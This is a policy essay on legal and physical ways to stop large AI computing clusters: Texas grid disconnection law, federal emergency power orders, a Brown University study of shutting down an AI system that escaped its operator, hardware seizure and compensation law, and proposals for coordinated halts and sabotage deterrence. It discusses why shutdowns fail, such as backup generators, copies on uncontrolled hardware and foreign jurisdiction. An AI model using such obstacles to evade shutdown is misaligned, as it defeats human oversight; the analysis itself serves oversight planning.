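Texas has the law that most resembles an off-switch for data centres. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, remotely disconnect very large electricity users when the grid is under extreme stress. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* explains that the law covers customers who use at least 75 megawatts. Abilene's computing equipment alone uses 11 times that. The law also provides for installing the switching equipment before a site is connected, when the work doesn't delay anyone's revenue.

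In an energy emergency, ERCOT can tell a data centre either to reduce its work or to switch to its own generators. An operator with enough generators can comply without stopping any chips. The law therefore lets ERCOT reduce demand on the grid, but an AI regulator could not rely on it to stop the computing.

Industry groups lobbied for 24 hours' notice before any disconnection. A day's notice is reasonable for a forecast heatwave, and it would make a disconnection very easy to undo, because the operator could save its work and move its customers elsewhere. But it would also let a dangerous training run continue for another day.

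It was also unclear which sites the law covered. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, asked the state's utility commission whether the new rules would apply to projects that were already waiting for a connection and planned to generate their own power. Its lawyers objected to a separate part of the law, which requires a review of up to 180 days for some private deals between power plants and data centres. They argued that this was unfair to developers who had invested billions without a chance to plan for it.

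### The Energy Department's emergency orders

The main federal power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In wartime or an emergency, it lets the energy secretary order, without notice or a hearing, the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024, and 61 in the two years to autumn 2026.

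Several of the recent orders concern data centres. In January 2026 the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) allowed PJM to direct backup generators at data centres and other large sites to run, as a last resort before cutting off ordinary customers. *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) answered Bryson's request in May. It required the generators to run if PJM called on them and let PJM enlist the utilities "as needed", but it left out the express permission to disconnect data centres that Bryson had asked for. A utility that disconnected a data centre against its owner's wishes would have had to argue that the order's general wording allowed it.

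The department granted the power again in early July, on 14 July (*Order No. 202-26-35*), on 1 September (*Order No. 202-26-41*) and in October. PJM seems to have come close to using it only once. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), issued on 3 July, says that conditions on the evening of 2 July had "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the generators, and describes tens of gigawatts of backup generation as still "largely untapped". In October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that more than 35 gigawatts remained unused nationwide, which is over 40 times the power of Abilene's computing equipment. Nothing in these statements suggests that PJM had ever given the instruction, so nobody knows how quickly hundreds of separate owners would respond.

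The orders are well designed for reversal. Those of January, May, early July and October each expired within a week, and the May and July orders required PJM to request any renewal before the end date. They also let generators wind down in an orderly way and exempted those that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, defence sites and similar users. By contrast, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice".

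However, these orders make it easier for data centres to keep running. Local air-quality rules often limit how long backup generators may operate, but section 202(c) protects owners from liability if complying with an order breaks an environmental law. One official might therefore disconnect a data centre during a grid emergency just after another had authorised its generators to run.

### Whether a reliability power could stop an AI system

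If the energy secretary wanted to disconnect a site because of a model running there, and the grid had plenty of power, the secretary would first have to show that this was an emergency under section 202(c). The statute lists sudden demand and various shortages, then adds "or other causes", which might cover almost anything if read alone.

A federal appeals court has read them much more narrowly. In May 2025, a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to retire, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open. The owner had planned the closure for years, and the state regulator and the regional grid operator had approved it. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) struck down the order. The court held that the power applies where the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply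 and the department, rather than the states, must act immediately. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) adds that the department's regulations define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply" of electricity. Running a dangerous model on a well-supplied grid does not meet either test.

If an AI system damaged power stations and caused a real shortage, the secretary could act. But the secretary can only order people to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity, and cutting off one customer is close to the opposite of delivery. Government lawyers might argue that the secretary can cut off a site by ordering its power delivered to somebody else. That argument is plausible when other customers are short of power, but weak otherwise. In wartime the secretary might not have to prove a shortage, but could still issue only the same kinds of order.

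An unlawful order could still work in practice. The court ruled nearly 16 months after the department first ordered the Michigan plant to stay open. Section 202(c) also protects anyone who obeys an order that a court later sets aside, according to National Law Review, so a utility would have little to lose by complying. The secretary could disconnect a data centre for a week on a doubtful legal theory and reconnect it long before a judge ruled, much as happened with Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

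Texas's power to disconnect data centres has the same limit, since it applies only when the grid is under stress. Engineers can also measure when a shortage has ended, and the reason for the disconnection ends with it. Nobody can measure the danger from a model in a comparable way, so a power borrowed from grid law would not include a suitable rule for switching the site back on.

Utilities sometimes cut power for reasons other than a shortage. In December 2025 Xcel Energy twice cut power to parts of Colorado's Front Range so that its lines would not start wildfires in high winds, according to Colorado Politics' *Power grid shutdowns in Colorado bring protection — and problems* (2026). State regulators had approved the practice. This is the closest precedent for cutting power on safety grounds, and it shows that a regulator can authorise a cut in advance. But the danger in Colorado came from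 the utility's own lines. The approval does not cover a customer whose computers are the danger, and a utility has no expertise in judging AI models.

### The Brown University study

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, asked whether US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control by cutting its power. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. They place a power cut last in a series of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

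| Step | Response | Who acts | Legal or practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system from networks and cancel its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of the accounts |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
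| 4 | Shut down the site | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or is out of reach, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the site's operator | Many private firms must act, under laws that are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the hardware is outside US jurisdiction |

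Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In a worse emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized company licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version or the machines. The company that adapted it does not own the building, whose owner may know nothing about the software. The utility's only customer there might be the building's owner, who has done nothing wrong.

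For this reason, they think the realistic route to a compulsory shutdown is through the courts, with a grid cut as "at best a weak backstop". A judge can order the people who control a site to switch off the machines and the generators together. The judge can also confine the order to one tenant, and lift it after hearing evidence that the danger has passed. A court order is therefore more effective than a grid cut and easier to reverse, but slower. If the operator disobeyed, marshals would have to enter the building, where they could turn the machines off themselves.

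The paper identifies five ways an order could fail, including difficulty finding the right building, uncertain law, and backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. It also criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to carry out the decision. This is a fair criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act, which lets a secretary order a shutdown but relies on the developer to perform it. Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September asks an expert panel to study how to implement an emergency stop, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), so California may produce a more practical proposal.

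The white paper concerns sites that run finished models, which are more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than training sites. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, even a 50-megawatt site would hold the equivalent of about 62,000 H100s, far more than one copy of a finished model needs. A large training cluster is visible from above and has a known owner and utility, so an overseer does not have to search for it. The overseer would still face the legal problem and the site's backup power, although that backup may be less complete.

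### What a sudden cut does to the site and the grid

If the generators also stopped, or the site had none, a training run would lose only the work since its last checkpoint. The equipment is at more risk, because liquid-cooled chips can overheat very quickly if the pumps stop while the chips are still running. The chips depend on sensors to switch them off in time. An operator with a few minutes of battery power can save its work, then stop the chips before the pumps.

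Some machines will also fail to restart. If, for example, 0.1% of the 400,000 chips planned for Abilene failed after a cut, the operator would have 400 faults to fix. At the failure rate Meta reported, a site of this size would have about 320 faults on an ordinary day. A large operator should therefore be able to repair the faults from a single cut easily, unless the cut damages shared cooling or power equipment.

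The effect on the grid is more worrying. Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use, second by second. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the stations briefly produce too much, and the voltage and frequency rise until operators or automatic controls reduce the supply. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued a "level three" alert about large computing sites. Roberts (2026), in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, explains that these sites can cut their demand by hundreds of megawatts almost instantly and cause disturbances that grow into widespread blackouts.

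A much larger loss followed two months later, on 22 July, when data centres in Northern Virginia stopped drawing power from PJM's grid. Early reports put the loss at about 3 gigawatts. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, gives a later figure of 3.8 gigawatts, the largest such loss in PJM's history. That is more than four and a half times the power of Abilene's computing equipment. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reports that the load vanished in seconds and points to a similar event that NERC investigated in 2024.

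PJM is now considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances instead of dropping off together. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that rules for data centres have to cover how they operate as well as what they pay. Such rules would still allow deliberate disconnections, as long as the grid operator knows when one is coming. With a few minutes' warning, the operator can manage the loss of a single gigawatt site. Disconnecting every large site in a region at once could repeat the Virginia event on a larger scale, so an overseer that wanted an industry-wide stop would have to disconnect the sites in stages.

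### Who else loses power, and how a site restarts

A utility's breaker usually cuts power to a whole site, although the model that worries the overseer may be running in only one hall. During the debate over Texas's Senate Bill 6, the data centre industry warned that disconnections could affect computers that support health care, emergency services, security and banking. The law protects customers it classes as "critical", but a site qualifies only if losing power would create a dangerous condition on the site itself. A data centre that runs the records system for a hospital 100 miles away might not qualify, even though the cut could endanger patients there.

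Breakers inside the building can cut power to a single hall or row of machines. Using them would spare the other tenants, keep the shared cooling running and disturb the grid less. But the operator controls them, so the overseer can use them only if the operator cooperates or a court compels it to. Otherwise the overseer would have to cut power to the whole building, which does the most harm to bystanders.

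Restoring power to a data centre after a deliberate cut should be simpler than restoring it after a storm, because the site's connection would normally be undamaged. In Colorado, restoring power took days because Xcel's lines had been through winds of more than 100 miles an hour and crews had to inspect every mile of them first. A local fire chief said that Xcel re-energised one broken line without repairing it and that the line started a small grass fire.

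The grid operator would still need enough supply to reconnect the site, and would probably want the load to return in steps. Inside the data centre, staff would restart the cooling, then the network and storage, and then the chips in batches, testing each batch before loading the checkpoint. Restarting the training run takes only minutes, but the whole process might take hours or a few days.

### Conditions on the grid connection

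Most of these problems are easier to solve before a site has power. A utility or state regulator could require a new site to have switches that stop its generators as well as its grid supply, and to put critical services on separate circuits. It could also require a tested plan for stopping and restarting each part. If the connection agreement named the authority that could order a stop and the grounds for one, officials would not have to rely on a strained reading of section 202(c). The agreement could also require each stop to have an end date.

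Developers have a strong reason to accept such terms. By autumn 2025, large users had asked ERCOT for 189 gigawatts of connections, nearly 69% of it for data centres, although duplicate and speculative requests inflated the total. In the Carnegie model, opening a 100-megawatt site a year late costs $543 million. If the site opened on time but had to stop for three days a year, it would lose about $20 million in annual revenue at the opening rate, or $100 million over five years. A developer that could avoid a year's wait by agreeing to those interruptions would save far more than it lost.

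PJM proposed a similar bargain, under which large sites could have connected without bringing new generating capacity if they agreed to reduce their demand ahead of grid emergencies. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that FERC rejected the plan on 9 October because it would intrude on the states' control of retail electricity rates and appeared to discriminate against large users. FERC did approve a registry of sites that use 50 megawatts or more, which will record their location, supply and expected growth rate.

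The registry would help officials find a large training cluster and its utility, but not learn what the chips were doing. The rejection suggests that AI safety conditions will have to come from the states or Congress. FERC objected even to a plan about electricity supply, so it would presumably be harder to persuade that a grid operator should set conditions on AI models.

The Trump administration has tried a voluntary version, with a draft agreement that asked technology companies to let grid operators reduce their electricity demand in an emergency and to make non-critical backup generators available (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Federal and State Policymakers Target AI Data Centers*, 2026). The commitments would also have covered sites the companies rent. But the draft included little about enforcement, and a company that broke its commitments in order to keep a valuable model running would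 mainly risk its reputation.

Some utilities already set terms according to what a customer's computers do. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency mining. A customer who gets a connection for another purpose faces different charges if Hydro-Québec discovers mining there within five years. A rule for AI would be harder to enforce, because a utility cannot tell from a meter whether a model is dangerous. An AI regulator would need to make that judgment, and the utility would only cut the power.

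A remote switch is also a security risk. Someone who gained control of the switches at many sites could deliberately cause a loss like the one in Virginia, so the designers would have to limit how much load any one command could disconnect. Nvidia's security chief raised a similar objection to kill switches in chips, but a false command to a breaker is much easier to undo than a lost signing key, because staff at the substation can close the breaker by hand.

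Conditions on new connections would not apply to existing clusters unless their operators asked for more power. New Carlisle's operator may have to, since Epoch AI expects the site's power to nearly double by early 2028. Strict terms could also persuade developers to generate their own electricity. The GRID Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would require new data centres of 20 megawatts or more to get their power off the grid and give existing ones ten years to switch. The bill is meant to protect household electricity bills, but it would leave utilities with nothing to disconnect. A state would then have to attach its conditions to the permits for the power plants, but Mississippi let the turbines at Southaven run without permits.

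## Seizing, storing or destroying the hardware

An overseer that cannot stop a cluster through its electricity supply could take the hardware instead. It could then run the cluster itself, hold the chips in storage or destroy them. The needs of the overseer and the losses of the owner differ in each case:

| Action | What the overseer needs | What the owner can get back | What the owner loses for good |
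|---|---|---|---|
| Run the cluster | Engineers, software, passwords and power, plus the weights if it wants to use the model | A working cluster with more wear | Time, some customers, and the secrecy of anything officials copied |
| Seal the chips in their racks | Guards, seals and cameras | The cluster, after a restart and tests | Time and some customers |
| Move the chips to a warehouse | Skilled crews, transport and suitable storage | The chips, but not the assembled network | Time, some customers and the cost of rebuilding |
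| Destroy the chips | Very little | Money at most | The equipment |

Running a cluster is the hardest of these. At the failure rate Meta reported, something would break every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and the engineers who know how to fix it work for the company that lost control of the cluster. American governments have often dealt with this problem by keeping the staff. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) describes how the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha in 1942, kept most of its 180 employees and left one of the owners in charge. This approach works when the government only wants the business's usual service, but it is much less suitable if officials seized a cluster because they did not trust its managers.

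If officials seize a building but not the model's weights, or not the keys that decrypt them, they have the computers but no usable model. If they do get the weights, they can copy them, and they could never prove to the developer afterwards that they had deleted every copy.

Storage needs fewer people, but a temporary move can permanently damage property that nobody meant to take. When the U.S. government took temporary use of warehouse space in June 1942, the occupant, General Motors, demolished its bins and fixtures to clear the space within 11 days, as the Supreme Court recorded in 1945.

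### Who can order a seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, a few hours before a strike was due to begin. He made the seizure easy to reverse. The companies' presidents became operating managers for the government, and the companies could keep paying dividends and debts. The secretary had to return each mill once he judged that the government no longer needed it and that it would keep running, but Truman set no deadline and left that judgment to the secretary alone.

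In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, 55 days after he ordered it, because Congress had not authorised it. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Congress could have authorised the seizure. According to an encyclopedia entry on the case, only two of the six justices in the majority insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority. The Court might therefore be more willing to uphold a president's seizure of a cluster in a graver emergency, but the president could not count on it.

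A judge had ordered the government out of the mills on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day, so the government kept the mills until the case ended. A gigawatt cluster left idle for 55 days would lose roughly $3.5 billion in revenue. The Court also noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for unlawfully seized property. The owner of an unlawfully seized cluster might therefore get it back without compensation for the lost time.

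In 1952 the Defense Production Act gave the president the power to requisition property, but the government told the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. That part of the act lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the main powers that remain, which are to make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work and to finance production.

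The president might try to use the first of these to order so much of a cluster's computing time that the developer had little left for training. That would displace a training run without anyone taking possession of the chips. But the power exists to obtain goods and services for national defence, and a court might reject an order whose real purpose was to keep a cluster busy.

A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would restrict this power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Since the president declares national emergencies, the restriction might not be very strong. Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) announced a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December and extends many other programmes. An August draft from the Senate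 Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the act, so Congress has probably kept the act in force until about the same date.

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Lawyers call this a taking. Taxpayers bear much of the cost of stopping a cluster if it counts as a taking, and the owner bears it otherwise.

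A government that takes over a business and runs it has to pay, even if it leaves the managers in place. In May 1943 the U.S. government took over most of the nation's coal mines to avert a strike. It flew the American flag at every mine, put up signs reading "United States Property" and had mine officials act as its agents. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking, although it had lasted only five months.

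The justices disagreed about which losses the government should cover. Pewee's mine lost $36,128.96 during the seizure, and the company received $2,241.26, mostly for higher wages that a government board had required. Four justices thought a government running a business should keep the profits and bear the losses. Justice Stanley Reed, who cast the deciding vote, thought it should pay only for losses it had caused. On Reed's view, officials who took over a developer that was already losing money, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, would not have to cover the losses it would have made anyway.

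The government may owe nothing if it leaves the equipment with its owner and forbids its use. In October 1942 the U.S. War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order stood for almost 33 months. The owners sued, and the government estimated its possible liability at $30 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied them compensation because the board had never taken possession of the mines and the closure was a reasonable wartime regulation.

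The board had let the owners do the minimum work needed to keep the mines safe, accessible and in repair. A similar exception for a cluster would cover its stored data, cooling system and routine maintenance. Under the order, fewer gold miners than officials had hoped moved to the mines that needed them, which suggests that a government that closes or seizes a laboratory should not expect the researchers to go where officials want.

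A long stop can also go uncompensated in peacetime. A planning agency froze development around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked on a land-use plan, and landowners sued. The Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) reports that the Supreme Court required no compensation. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) explains that such a freeze is not automatically a taking. Courts must consider the facts of each case, including how much the owner lost and what it could reasonably have expected when it invested.

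These cases give officials a financial reason to order an owner to leave a cluster idle instead of seizing it. In the earlier example, an idle gigawatt cluster costs $753 million a month. The chips are idle either way, but the government probably owes rent if it holds the cluster, while the owner may bear the whole cost if the government only orders it not to switch the cluster on.

The owner could still reply that the gold was in the ground in 1945 and the land at Lake Tahoe had not worn out, whereas a cluster that stands idle for 33 months loses 55% of a five-year life. A court that looks at the facts of each case might decide that such a long closure had in effect taken part of the equipment. The gold mine and Lake Tahoe decisions don't settle this.

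Storage by the government falls between the decided cases. Officials might argue that they were removing a danger and had no use for the chips. *Kimball Laundry* offers them some support, since the U.S. Supreme Court treated losses from the "police power", the general power to protect public safety, as part of "the burden of common citizenship". The owner would answer that the gold mine owners lost because nobody had taken possession of their property, whereas storing chips in a government warehouse is plainly possession. The owner's argument looks stronger if the chips are harmless in themselves and only one use of them is dangerous.

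Owners aren't always entitled to compensation when a government deliberately destroys their property. In 1952 the US Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose terminals in Manila the US Army had blown up to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A government that destroyed chips in wartime to prevent their theft could cite that case, but the case would be a much weaker precedent for destroying them in peacetime.

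### Chips that come back two years older

Suppose that the government seizes a new gigawatt cluster and returns it in perfect condition after two years. If equipment lasts L years and loses value evenly, a seizure of t years uses up a share t/L of it. The servers and networking, which cost $26 billion and last five years, have lost

2/5 × $26 billion = $10.4 billion

The building and utility works, which cost $12 billion and last 15 years, have lost another $1.6 billion in value. The owner has everything back, but it is worth $12 billion less. The chips permanently lose 40% of their value in a two-year seizure, and only money can compensate the owner for that loss.

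*Kimball Laundry* shows how a court might calculate that money. The Army kept the laundry for three years and four months, and the owners asked for the fall in its market value over that time. The Court preferred the rent they could probably have charged, which covered normal depreciation, and approved an extra payment for damage beyond ordinary wear. The jury had set the rent at $70,000 a year and the damage payment at $45,776.03.

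The Court chose rent partly because, under the rule it rejected, an owner might receive nothing if market prices had not fallen in the meantime. The rent of an H100 rose by about half between January and August 2026. If resale prices also rose, an owner whose chips the government held for those months would have received nothing under that rule.

A cluster's rent is hard to estimate. Rent that covered only the $753 million a month in depreciation and interest would total $18 billion over two years. At the Carnegie report's opening rate of nearly $2 billion a month, less electricity, the total would be up to $47 billion, more than the cluster cost to build. The market rent would fall as the chips aged, and would fall further if the law barred their use for large training runs. Even so, a government could not safely assume that borrowing a cluster would be cheaper than buying one.

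The laundry had no other plant, so it suspended its business and lost its customers. The Court held that the government must also pay for any value in those customer relationships that the owners could have sold. It distinguished the laundry from owners who lose a building but can carry on elsewhere. A developer with a single cluster would therefore have a better claim for lost customers than one that could serve them from another site. Neither could expect much for a lost lead over competitors, because the Court excluded any value that matters only to a particular owner.

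The 40% figure also depends on better chips continuing to come out. If a halt covered chip factories too, the stored chips would still be among the best when they came back into use, and might have lost very little value. Seizing one company's cluster is therefore harder to remedy than a halt that applies to everyone.

### Gathering chips in monitored sites

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) discusses a halt of that kind. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They want governments to prepare for a coordinated halt, and they list reversibility "once safety is assured" among the things its designers must consider.

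Governments would first trace AI chips through the records of manufacturers and distributors, then gather them in a small number of registered, secure data centres. Inspectors would count the chips periodically, and resident inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras would watch the sites between counts. The chips could stay off or do work that inspectors had verified as safe. The second option would lose far less of the chips' value because owners could keep earning money from them.

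Barnett and colleagues rate each measure by how ready the technology is:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracing shipments of chips | High |
| Periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres | High |
| Controls on a whole data centre, such as off-switches or limits on the links between chips | High |
| Gathering chips in declared data centres | Medium |
| Tracking location through the chips themselves | Low |
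| Monitoring or restricting work through hardware or software | Low |

Governments already have the technology to count chips and keep them switched off, but not to check in detail what running chips are doing. The rating for off-switches is more optimistic than Ansari's, but Ansari was rating switches built into the chips, whereas a data centre can use its ordinary power controls. Limiting the links between chips is probably the best available option for an owner. An overseer could remove and store the fast network equipment, which inference hardly needs, and leave the chips serving customers.

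Seizing or destroying existing chips would not achieve much by itself. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, destroying every AI chip today would remove only a tenth of the stock that would otherwise exist in two years, provided the factories kept to their schedule. For this reason, they also describe a moratorium on making chips. Advanced chip factories are few, large and fragile, and rival states could use satellite images and electricity consumption to check that the factories had stopped.

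One objection is that gathering chips in one place makes them easier to seize. The host country could expel the inspectors and keep everything inside, including foreign-owned chips. Having each major power host its own chips would remove that danger, but each could then restart them. Barnett and colleagues also accept that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI development. They reply that if governments wait until dangerous systems are in use, they will need far more invasive measures, and even those may not work.

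### Iran's centrifuges and its reactor

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers used both storage and destruction. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. It kept about 6,100 installed and put most of the rest into storage at its Natanz site, where international inspectors monitored them. It also had an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, another bomb material. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete. The US government estimated that under the deal Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

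The United States left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In July 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits one by one. It put stored centrifuges back into use alongside newer models, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Restoring the reactor was much slower. Iran's nuclear chief said in 2019 that the country had secretly bought spare tubes for it, but the reactor was still not operating when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

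Operators are more willing to accept a stop they can undo, although being able to undo it also makes it possible for them to break it. Storing its centrifuges protected Iran when the other side left the deal first. Iran might well have refused to sign if the deal had required it to destroy them. A government that doubted its rivals' promises would have the same reason to store its chips rather than destroy them.

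What monitored storage gives the other parties is time to respond. Let R be the time an operator needs to reinstall its chips, T the time it then needs to train a dangerous model, and D the time before inspectors notice. The warning time is

W = R + T − D

Suppose training takes three months and inspectors notice a breach within two weeks. If the chips are in a warehouse and take two months to reinstall, the other parties have four and a half months to react before training finishes. If the chips are sealed in their racks and can restart within a week, the other parties have less than three months. Sealing the chips in their racks keeps the cluster in better condition but leaves less time to react.

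Better algorithms also shorten T, so the warning time shrinks even if nobody touches the seals. A stored chip can become more dangerous while losing most of its market value. Barnett and colleagues would therefore ban some research on algorithms during a halt, but such a ban is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

A treaty could lengthen the warning time by combining the two methods Iran used. For example, the operator might keep its chips at home while another country held the network equipment, so that the operator could not quickly rebuild a large cluster in secret. But the operator would then depend on that country to return the equipment.

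The comparison with Iran is weakest over long periods. Some of the deal's limits were to last 10 or 15 years, and a stored centrifuge is still useful after that. A chip stored for ten years is nearly worthless if new chips keep arriving elsewhere. Storing chips for more than about five years would in practice amount to slowly destroying them, and an owner would be right to ask from the start to be compensated for their destruction.

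### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree on inspections might threaten each other's clusters instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage its rivals' AI projects to deter them from building systems that could upset the balance of power. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to physical attacks on the data centre. Barnett and colleagues note that the strategy also includes export controls and tighter security for model weights, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

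If the threat of attack works, nobody damages anything, and the threatened state can resume its project once its rivals are satisfied. If it fails, the rivals may attack, and the most effective attacks are also the hardest to reverse. Crashing a training run sets it back only to its last checkpoint. To stop the run for months, the attacker has to corrupt the checkpoints, wreck the equipment or keep attacking.

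An attack also has none of the safeguards that make other stops reversible. A rival government decides to attack and may have misread its intelligence. The victim cannot appeal and could not realistically collect compensation. Supporters reply that rival states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that clear threats make a surprise attack less likely. That is a fair argument for stating what would provoke an attack, but it does not help a state that has been attacked by mistake.

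Barnett and colleagues consider even more drastic measures for an AI system that has escaped and spread to ordinary computers. They suggest research on shutting down parts of the electricity grid, on cyberweapons that spread widely, and on electromagnetic pulses that would disable electronics over a large area. They are unsure whether any of these would work. An electromagnetic pulse could also destroy hospital equipment and other electronics unrelated to the system.

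### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical military attack on public cloud infrastructure. Amazon confirmed the damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge*, for the Associated Press, that the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water used to put out fires caused further damage in some places.

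Amazon's expectations worsened over the next six months. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes an early estimate that recovery would take "at least a day". By 30 April the company expected recovery in the UAE to take several months, according to Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September Amazon said it could not restore access in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones (groups of one or more data centres). The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the company promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

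Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers lost their data permanently. Most customers in Bahrain kept theirs because they moved it in time. After the first damage in March, Amazon advised them to leave the region, which stayed available until a second zone failed in April. A developer with a checkpoint in another country would likewise lose the cluster but keep the progress saved in the checkpoint.

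The data centres hit in these strikes were cloud sites serving banks, businesses and governments, and nobody has described them as training clusters. RUSI thinks Iran probably targeted them deliberately, to harm the Gulf states and the United States, to disrupt daily life and perhaps to learn whether the sites supported enemy forces. The strikes are therefore evidence of what an attack does to a data centre, but not of whether it can stop an AI project.

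RUSI also considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using the sites. Cloud companies don't publish what runs where, and they can move much of it between countries. A state that wanted to sabotage a dangerous model would have the same trouble locating it if it was already serving customers from several sites. A large training run is easier to target because it needs one tightly connected cluster, though the attacker would still have to learn which model the cluster was training.

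The UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data centre project. According to the Reuters report in The Times of Israel, it is considering spreading the facilities out, putting some underground and making them resistant to blasts. Those changes would make the chips harder to destroy and harder to find in satellite images, and would give inspectors more sites to watch.

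## The case for acting early and the case against new stopping powers

An overseer that wanted the UAE's new data centres to stay easy to inspect would do best to ask now, while the builders are still revising their plans. Many people likewise argue that governments should set limits on clusters before they are built, because people come to depend on them afterwards. Critics of AI regulation reason similarly about governments, arguing that legislators should not create a power to stop AI systems because officials will not want to give it up.

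### Setting limits before construction

The case for acting early has four premises:

1. A government can change a cluster cheaply before anyone builds it, but learns how dangerous it is only afterwards.
2. Early choices about how to build clusters reinforce themselves.
3. What a government learns by waiting is worth more than the delay costs.
4. Limits on the clusters a government controls reduce the total danger.

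If all four are true, limits should come before construction. These limits could be less drastic than a moratorium, such as a rule that every new site must have a tested way to stop and restart.

David Collingridge observed in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

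Lock-in can happen even though AI chips last only about five years, because the rest of the cluster and the habits of the people who use the models last longer. Replacing the chips may give a government that missed its first chance to act another one, but it does little to free a government that depends on a model, as the Pentagon came to depend on Claude.

Collingridge thought forecasts of harm were unreliable, so he recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, rather than early government action in every case. That advice favours allowing clusters on the condition that somebody can stop and restart them, over banning them or permitting them unconditionally.

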